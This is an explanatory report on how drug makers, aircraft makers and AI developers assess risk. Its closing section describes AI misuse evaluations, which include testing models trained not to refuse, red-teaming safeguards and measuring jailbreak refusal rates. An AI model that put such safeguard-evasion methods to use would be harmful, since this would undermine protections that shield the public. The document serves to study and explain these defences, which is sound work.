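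If a new drug acts on the brain, its maker has to assess how attractive it would be to people who abuse drugs. Chemists compare it with known drugs of abuse, and researchers test whether rats will press a lever repeatedly to get more of it. The maker also checks whether volunteers in ordinary trials reported feeling euphoric. If these signs are worrying, the maker may run a human abuse potential study with a few dozen experienced recreational users who are not dependent. They take a placebo, a known drug of abuse and several doses of the new drug on different days, without knowing which is which. Some of the doses are well above the medical one. The participants rate how much they like each on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If they gave the placebo 51, the known drug 85 and the new drug 80 (invented scores), the maker would have good reason to expect abuse.

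Such a study compares the drug with others whose history of abuse is known. It can't predict how many people will abuse the drug or who they will be, but the comparison is often enough to decide what precautions the drug needs. Makers who claim that an opioid tablet resists abuse have to do more testing. In its 2015 guidance, FDA asks them to have laboratory staff try to defeat the design by grinding, heating and dissolving the tablets, as a determined user might.

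The federal health department then sends a medical and scientific evaluation to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Controlled Substances Act lists eight factors for the two agencies to consider, including the drug's potential for abuse, any existing pattern of abuse and the danger to public health. The DEA places a controlled drug in one of five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, which brings controls that apply no matter how carefully the maker wrote the label. Pharmacies can't refill a prescription for it, the DEA limits how much companies may make, and distributors must look for and report suspicious orders.

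### Restricting who can get the drug

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when ordinary labelling isn't enough to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Some strategies only provide information or training, while the strictest control who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Isotretinoin, for example, treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must enrol in its programme, and a patient who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before starting treatment.

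A required restriction may still fail. FDA required a REMS for fast-acting fentanyl products. These are meant for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids ("opioid-tolerant" patients) and can kill people who are not. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) obtained the programme's assessment reports and published their findings in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to insurance claims, between a third and just over half of the patients who received these products were not opioid-tolerant. The makers and FDA had foreseen this precise danger and had data showing that the precaution was not working well, but they made no substantial changes for years.

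In the EU, a drug maker must submit a risk management plan with its application for a new drug. The plan lists important risks that the evidence has established or only suggests, along with "missing information", such as the drug's effects in pregnancy if the trials excluded pregnant women. This lets the maker identify groups of people it hasn't studied, even if nobody has thought of the dangers they might face. The maker then states how it will study each gap and reduce each risk. It must also discuss whether people might misuse the drug for illegal purposes.

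### Prescribing outside the approved use

Once a drug is on sale, American doctors can legally prescribe it for conditions the FDA never approved it to treat. This off-label prescribing is common, and an off-label drug may be the best treatment available for some children and patients with rare diseases. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that off-label use accounted for 21% of the use of common drugs in 2001, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

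FDA does not make drug makers test every use a doctor might try. It generally forbids them to promote unapproved uses, but knowing that doctors prescribe a drug off-label does not by itself break that rule. The maker still has to report harm from off-label use, and FDA can require a warning about such a use if it is common and dangerous. In 2005, after examining 17 trials, the agency ordered its strongest warning for newer antipsychotics, which doctors were giving to elderly people with dementia although FDA had not approved them for that use. In a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5% of patients on the drugs died, compared with about 2.6% of those on a placebo.

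A drug maker's duty grows as evidence about a use accumulates. This is a workable way to handle open-ended use, but patients may take a drug off-label for years before anyone studies the risk.

### What makers must report

Drug makers have different reporting deadlines before and after approval. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* covers the rules for drugs in trials ("IND" stands for investigational new drug), and its *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* covers the rules for approved drugs.

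| What the maker learns | Stage | Deadline for telling FDA |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected suspected reaction killed a patient or put one at immediate risk of death | Trials | 7 calendar days after first receiving the information |
| A suspected reaction was both serious and unexpected | Trials | 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies |
| Another study or a laboratory test suggests a significant risk to people, or a known serious reaction has become markedly more frequent | Trials | 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies |
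| An adverse event was both serious and unexpected | On sale | 15 calendar days after first receiving the information |
| Any other adverse event | On sale | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly, with some exceptions |

The seven-day deadline applies only to trials. Under the regulation, which is binding, the 15-day period for a drug in trials begins on the day the maker decides that the information qualifies for reporting. A plain-language FDA page instead gives the start as the day the maker first receives the information.

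"Serious" covers death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and other important medical events, which can include drug dependency. For an approved drug, an event is "unexpected" if it is absent from the current label, or is more severe or specific than the label describes. If the label mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. The maker can therefore apply the test by comparing the report with the label, without deciding what a careful company should have foreseen.

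During trials, the maker reports an event as a suspected reaction only if some evidence links it to the drug. One case of a rare liver injury that drugs are known to cause may be enough, whereas heart attacks among elderly patients count only if they are more frequent in the group taking the drug. After approval, the maker must report an adverse event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, and the definition of an adverse event expressly includes harm from abuse and deliberate overdose. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the event. If a maker does not keep records or file reports, FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

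Once reports arrive, FDA and the maker look for safety signals. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drugs describes a signal as a concern about more adverse events than expected from a product's use. Even one case can count as a signal, for instance if a reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when she resumed it. Investigators then read similar reports and may compare the medical records of people who did and did not take the drug. If the risk looks real, FDA can order further studies or a new warning. The maker can also strengthen many warnings before FDA approves the wording.

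If a drug's benefits no longer outweigh its risks, the maker usually stops selling it voluntarily, although FDA can revoke its approval after offering a hearing. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines withdrawals worldwide. Label changes are a more routine response, and FDA reports that the safety information makers add to labels comes most often from individual patients' cases.

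### How much goes unreported

A drug maker can report only the side effects it learns about. In the United States, the law requires companies to report them, but doctors and patients mostly do so voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and in half of the studies the share was between 82% and 98%. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was still 85%.

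Later work found that under-reporting varies enormously, although people often quote the 94% as if it applied to every drug. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared reports in the agency's database with the number of reactions expected from prescribing data and known rates. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For biological drugs and drugs with a small gap between an effective and a harmful dose, the FDA received about 20% to 33% of the minimum expected number of serious events. Some individual estimates exceeded 100%, so the expected numbers must be rough.

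Requiring hospitals to report serious drug reactions doesn't necessarily fix underreporting. Canada introduced such a requirement in December 2019 under Vanessa's Law. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from a Quebec heart and lung hospital, half from before 2020 and half from 2020 and 2021. They found 302 serious adverse events and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them to the national regulator, before or after the law took effect. The hospital's registry listed 76 reports from about 32,000 stays after the law took effect. If serious events were as common in all those stays as in the 2020 and 2021 records, staff reported roughly 0.4% of them. The reporting rate for actual drug reactions may be higher, because the researchers counted any harmful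 event in a patient taking medicine unless there was proof that the medicine was not the cause. The study also covered only one hospital, partly during the pandemic.

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that lack of training and knowledge was a barrier to reporting in all of them. Fear of blame or legal trouble was a barrier in 30. In many studies, staff also lacked time or never heard what became of their reports. A law that only adds a penalty addresses few of these barriers and may make the fear worse.

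The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports in the American and Canadian databases contained only 30% of the information the researchers looked for. FDA has made its reports easier to find. In March 2026, it began moving seven databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs and other products, into one system that publishes reports in real time (FDA, 2026). Companies' reporting duties stay the same (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

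A few reports of a very rare condition can reveal a drug's danger even if doctors report only one case in ten. Reports are much less helpful when a drug makes a common illness more common, because a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack.

### Vioxx

That is what happened with rofecoxib, an arthritis drug that Merck sold as Vioxx and that was meant to relieve pain while causing fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. About 5,000 people took it in trials before approval, and those trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The rule of three did not help because some patients would have had heart attacks without the drug, so only a comparison between groups could reveal the danger.

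| Date | What Merck and FDA learned or did |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | FDA approved Vioxx |
| 2000 | In a trial of 8,076 people called VIGOR, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on the older painkiller naproxen |
| September 2001 | FDA warned Merck that its promotion minimised the heart findings |
| April 2002 | Merck added the VIGOR results to the label |
| September 2004 | In a trial of 2,586 people called APPROVe, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug |

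The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the VIGOR trial reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that the article had left out three more, which at least two of its authors had known about well before publication. Merck replied that those three had occurred after the trial's cut-off date for counting such events.

Merck's main explanation was that Vioxx only looked dangerous because naproxen, the drug it was compared with, had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not rule this out. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) later combined the available trials and found that by the end of 2000 they already showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks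 with Vioxx as with the comparison treatments. The paper concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. In 2005, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from trials and medical records to the whole country. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

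Testing worked fairly well in this case, since a trial produced a strong warning within about a year of approval. The FDA had the results too, but it could not order a label change until Congress gave it that power in 2007, so it negotiated with Merck over the wording for more than a year. A duty to report would have added little on its own, because the FDA already had the most important finding.

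### OxyContin

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995, and Purdue Pharma began selling it the next year. Each tablet contained a large dose of oxycodone and released it over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed a tablet and swallowed, snorted or injected it could get the whole dose at once.

Purdue and FDA knew that crushing OxyContin tablets was dangerous. The first label told patients to swallow them whole because a broken or crushed tablet could release a potentially toxic dose. Congress's audit office suggested in 2003 that this warning might have shown people how to abuse the drug. Yet the same label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug. That belief may have been reasonable for intact tablets, but it did not hold for people who crushed them to defeat the slow release, which the label itself showed was possible.

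Purdue promoted OxyContin heavily for ordinary long-term pain, and annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000 (Van Zee, 2009, *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*). The company maintained that it first learned of widespread abuse in early 2000. But federal prosecutors found that Purdue had known of significant abuse in the drug's first years on the market and had concealed it, according to a confidential prosecution report that *The New York Times* described in 2018. In 2001 FDA removed the claim about abuse from the label and added its strongest kind of warning. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction and abuse. The affiliate and three executives agreed to pay more than $600 million.

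In August 2010 Purdue replaced its OxyContin tablets with a version that was hard to crush and turned into a thick gel in water. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed about 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years later. Many had switched from OxyContin to other opioids, most often heroin.

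*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths in the United States began to climb the month after Purdue introduced crush-resistant OxyContin tablets in 2010. They rose faster in places where people had had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. The paper estimated that each prescription opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Heroin was also becoming easier to get in some areas, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the timing and geography make it hard to attribute the whole rise to supply. By 2010 many people already depended on OxyContin and had a reason to look for a substitute. Far fewer would have done so if Purdue had sold a crush-resistant tablet in 1996.

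## How do aircraft makers assess failures and attacks?

Engineers estimate an airliner's chance of disaster from the failure rates of its individual parts. Drug makers learn how harmful a drug is mainly by giving it to people and counting the side effects, but airliner makers can't count crashes in the same way, because no regulator would let an aircraft fly if it crashed often enough to produce good statistics. The engineers' method leaves out hijackers, and it depends heavily on how pilots react when something breaks.

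### Listing what can go wrong

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The main rule for the aircraft's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a nearly identical rule, CS 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a maker can show that its aircraft meets the US rule.

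Engineers start with what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on a runway, and ask how each function could go wrong. The brakes might fail completely, work on one side only or come on during take-off. Each is a failure condition, meaning an effect on the aircraft, whatever its cause. Engineers can list these conditions before they know how the brakes will work, and without thinking of every leak or software mistake that might cause them. Few conditions are disastrous for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites losing control beyond recovery and losing all cockpit displays while flying on instruments as examples.

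The engineers then put each condition into a class according to its worst effects, and the class determines how often it may occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
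| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious injury or death for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Failure conditions that do not affect safety have no probability limit. Because failure rates are never exact, the FAA accepts results up to about three times the limit in the two most severe classes.

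The class also determines how much work the maker has to do. A hazardous or catastrophic condition usually needs a detailed quantitative analysis. For a major condition, the maker can often rely on a review of the design and a good record on similar aircraft. Engineers use judgement to choose the class, and a condition they rate too low will get less scrutiny than it deserves.

### Where one in a billion comes from

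British regulators worked out the limit in the 1960s, while preparing to certify Concorde. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents. They then assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the systems' share of the risk equally among them.

10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together

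10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each condition

The division let engineers assess each condition separately, which was much easier than adding up the probabilities of all of them. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. None of the three inputs was precise, and the 100 was a convenient assumption.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time. But if each aircraft had 100 such conditions, the makers should expect about nine accidents, although in practice many conditions are far below the limit. The risk of a complex system depends on the sum of its tiny probabilities, a problem that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) drew attention to in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* when they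 looked to aerospace for lessons about auditing AI.

Nobody could confirm the figure by test flying. By the rule of three, a maker would need three billion accident-free flight hours to be 95% confident of meeting it, which would take this fleet 1,000 years. Instead, the maker can measure how often parts such as pumps and valves fail and calculate the accident rate from those measurements.

### When two failures have one cause

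The usual tool for the calculation is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure condition and branches down to the failures that could produce it. Suppose two hydraulic channels move an aircraft's elevators, which point the nose up or down, and either channel is enough. Each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. Losing the elevators is catastrophic, and it happens only if channel A and channel B both fail. On a one-hour flight, the probability is

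10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit. But multiplying the two figures is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one channel failure in 100 comes from something that disables both channels, such as a fire where their pipes run side by side. The tree then needs another branch, and its probability has to be added:

10⁻¹⁰ + (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The aircraft is now about 100 times over the limit. Better pumps would hardly help, because almost all the risk comes from the fire, and a third channel would be useless if the fire could reach it too.

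In 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that the pilots had no procedure for it. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, but more than 110 of the 296 people on board died.

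The FAA therefore asks makers to look for shared causes of failure. They check what is installed close together in each part of the aircraft, study outside events such as bird strikes and lightning, and look for design or maintenance mistakes that might affect every channel. Software needs particular attention because two computers running the same program share its mistakes. As with cars, developers must follow a stricter process where a malfunction could do more damage.

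Regulators also reject some calculations of how likely a failure is. In guidance on vibrations that can tear an aircraft apart, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, from 2020, tells makers not to treat the loss of two hydraulic systems as extremely improbable, even if they calculate that it is. The FAA likewise expects makers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and to ensure that such a failure is not catastrophic. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic.

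Another danger is a backup that has already failed without anyone noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails silently 4 times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, there is a 1 in 250 chance that it has failed. The aircraft is lost only if a second, much rarer failure follows, and the combined probability is about one in a billion per flight. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's revision of the rule, limits the chance that a hidden failure in such a pair is present to 1 in 1,000, so the part would not comply even though the combined probability looks acceptable. Checking it every 250 hours would meet the limit.

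### Designing against attack

An attacker can deliberately create a shared cause of failure, for instance by placing a bomb next to several hydraulic lines. The probability limits do not cover such attacks. The FAA's guidance lists outside events that engineers should consider, including lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Engineers have no equivalent of a failure rate for hijackers, just as they have none for hackers who attack cars.

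The FAA faced a similar difficulty with escape slides and emergency lighting. People evacuate aircraft in so many circumstances that the agency couldn't define scenarios for the analysis, so it exempted the equipment from the probability limits and instead required particular features and reliability tests.

Section 25.795 lists the features an aircraft must have to protect against attacks. A cockpit door must withstand a 300-joule blow, a steady pull of 250 pounds on its handle and small-arms fire. Larger airliners also need a place where the crew can put a suspected bomb to minimize damage, an interior that is easy to search, and physical separation between vital systems and their backups. A maker can test or inspect all of these without estimating the chance of a hijacking.

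No door can stop a bomb in a suitcase, so the law divides the work.

| Who | Main duties against attack in the United States |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Build in the required doors, separation and other protective features |
| Airline | Keep the cockpit door locked in flight, train crews and follow an approved security programme |
| Airport | Control who can reach aircraft and restricted areas |
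| Federal government | Screen passengers and bags, gather intelligence and place air marshals on some flights |

Hijackers had been seizing airliners for decades before 11 September 2001, but cockpit doors did not have to resist a determined intruder. After the attacks that day, the FAA required American airlines to fit reinforced doors by April 2003. The rules against attack are clear and easy to enforce, but they deal mostly with methods that attackers have already used.

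A safeguard against one attacker can help another. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the reinforced door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed this advice the next year.

Aircraft makers must do their own analysis of hacking. Since 2021, European rules for new designs have required them to protect systems from deliberate electronic interference that could endanger the aircraft. The FAA had long imposed similar conditions on individual models, and in August 2024 it proposed making them a general rule.

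### What makers assume about pilots

Pilots make mistakes, but they also act as a safeguard. The safety assessment usually assumes, for example, that the crew will shut down an engine that catches fire. The FAA wants the maker to check that the crew would get a warning, recognise it and have time to respond. Complex cases may need tests in a simulator.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable, the maker can treat the correct response as certain. This avoids inventing a number, but the calculation then ignores crews who would respond incorrectly.

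Designers can make mistakes less likely or less harmful. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* suggests guards over switches whose effects pilots can't reverse, and displays that help them notice an error and undo it. It also advises against adding too many protections, because if these become a nuisance, crews may find "inventive means to circumvent them", with effects the designer did not expect. This kind of misuse is well-meant, and designers can anticipate it by watching how crews work.

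### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied heavily on pilots when it designed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

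MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and tilted the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A fault in a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wings met the air could activate the new version. If the pilots corrected the tilt and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would activate again a few seconds later.

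Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified this as a major condition in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor and Boeing did not have to do the most rigorous analysis. The classification assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the controls and correct the tail within about four seconds. They could also cut power to the tail's motor, as they would for other faults that moved the tail.

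The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement in practice. That fault would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots were supposed to be the backup for the sensor, but its failure also made their job much harder, a shared cause that Boeing's assessment had missed.

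To see how much the assumption mattered, suppose the sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, an invented rate that would be acceptable for a major condition. If one crew in 100 then fails to recover, a figure the FAA itself later used, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the catastrophic limit allows.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. A congressional inquiry reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. With the FAA's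 agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot travelling with them in the cockpit, cut power to the motor in the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. Their written report did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had switched off the motor. Mechanics worked on the reported symptoms and cleared the aircraft to fly.

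The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain corrected the tail more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not keep up the corrections. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, and Boeing began changing the software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but the FAA let the plane keep flying.

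On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after take-off. This crew knew about MCAS and cut power to the tail's motor, but at high speed they could not turn the tail back by hand. When they restored power, MCAS activated again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

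Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, a faulty repair and poor teamwork in the cockpit. Ethiopia's final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but complained that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. The design and the crews' mistakes can both have contributed, but the mistakes do not excuse the design, because it was acceptable only if ordinary crews would cope with a malfunction.

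The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the congressional inquiry blamed the agency for weak oversight. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know about the 2016 changes to MCAS. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, but they made another deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

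### What changed afterwards

The MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time both show a high angle, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The law also required the FAA to ask for clearer records of how quickly makers expect pilots to respond to failures. The FAA included this in its 2024 guidance, although it still considers the probability of crew errors too difficult to calculate.

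The 2024 revision also added an explicit ban on catastrophic single failures to section 25.1309. The earlier text, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required only that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable, although the FAA's guidance had long gone further. The change drew mainly on work that FAA advisers had finished in 2010. The ban would not have stopped Boeing from using one sensor, because Boeing had not classified the condition as catastrophic.

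### What makers and airlines must report

FAA's revised assessment rules apply before an aircraft enters service. Other rules make companies report what goes wrong afterwards.

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | It determines that a defect caused one of a list of events, such as a fire or a loss of flight control | 24 hours, with extra time at weekends |
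| US airline, to FAA | A listed failure, malfunction or defect | 96 hours after the end of the day's reporting period |
| US operator, to the NTSB | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately |
| Pilots, engineers, controllers and others in the EU | A listed event that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| EU companies, including manufacturers | The same kinds of event | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |

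The last two duties come from EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It covers events that could have endangered an aircraft if left uncorrected, so many near misses must be reported. A company that finds an actual or potential risk must send the authority its first analysis within 30 days and normally finish within three months. Employers generally cannot punish staff for an honest mistake they report, but this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

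The United States also has a voluntary reporting scheme. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA responded by setting up the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in 1976.

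Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because people were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send out warnings about urgent hazards and publish many of the reports. The system has received more than two million reports.

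A pilot who files a report also gets some protection. The FAA won't fine her or suspend her licence for breaking a rule if she did so unintentionally, filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names attached.

### Does reporting near misses make flying safer?

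Flying became much safer in the decades after the near-miss reporting system began, but this is weak evidence that the system helped. Engines, cockpit warnings, training and air traffic control all improved in the same period, and no comparable country or group of airlines went without near-miss reporting. The number of reports also can't show whether near misses became rarer, since a rise may only mean that more people chose to report.

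The TWA crash is better evidence of how a report could help, because the earlier near miss showed the exact danger in time to warn other airlines. Lion Air also had a warning the day before its crash. If the crew on that earlier flight had given a full account, mechanics would have known that the fault had nearly made the crew lose control of the aircraft.

More systematic evidence is mixed. A 2016 study in *Risk Analysis* by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley covered American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after learning from earlier accidents, whether their own or other companies', and from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study measured what followed the incidents themselves, so it does not isolate the effect of a reporting scheme.

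Collecting the information is also not enough if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA closed the helicopter route near the runway only after the collision.

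## Can AI developers assess severe misuse before release?

Aircraft makers can leave sabotage out of their probability calculations, but AI developers have to treat deliberate misuse as one of their main risks. They can test a model's capabilities before release. They know much less about who would use it to do harm, how often those people would try and how many would succeed.

### From a threat to a decision

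Frontier developers assess misuse in broadly similar ways. They start with a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm and how. For example, a small group with some scientific training might try to make a known biological weapon. The developers divide the attempt into stages, such as planning and laboratory work, and ask where an AI model could help.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards. It runs capability evaluations to check whether the model has reached that level. These often use a version trained not to refuse, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Next, the developer tests the safeguards by trying to get round them. Finally, it judges whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed much the same steps for each threat in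 its first Risk Report, in February 2026.

Results from safeguard tests can look more reassuring than they are, because an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten tricks each had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, all ten would fail only 41% of the time. Real tricks are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and account monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a stricter test, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

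### Measuring uplift

Developers try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. They do this because correct answers about a dangerous subject don't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. A model that answers 90% of questions about laboratory methods correctly may save a criminal only a few hours of reading if the answers are all in a textbook.

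The best way to measure how much a model helps with misuse is to give some people the model and others only the usual tools, then compare their success rates. For example, if 3% of people with the model complete a task and 2% of those without it do (invented figures), the model has raised the success rate by half, or one percentage point. Both figures matter because raising a one-in-a-million chance by half adds much less danger than raising a one-in-five chance by half.

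Deciding which tools the comparison group should have is harder. The available tools include other AI models, some of which anyone can download. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reported that the downloadable GLM-5.2 got as far in a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A developer could fairly point out that withholding a model achieves little if criminals can download one just as good. But if every developer compares its new model only with its rivals' latest ones, each release may appear to add almost nothing while the total help available to criminals keeps growing.

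*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing risks with "appropriate base cases". It would make sense to compare a new model both with the internet alone, to show how much risk AI has added altogether, and with current models, to show how much one more release would add.

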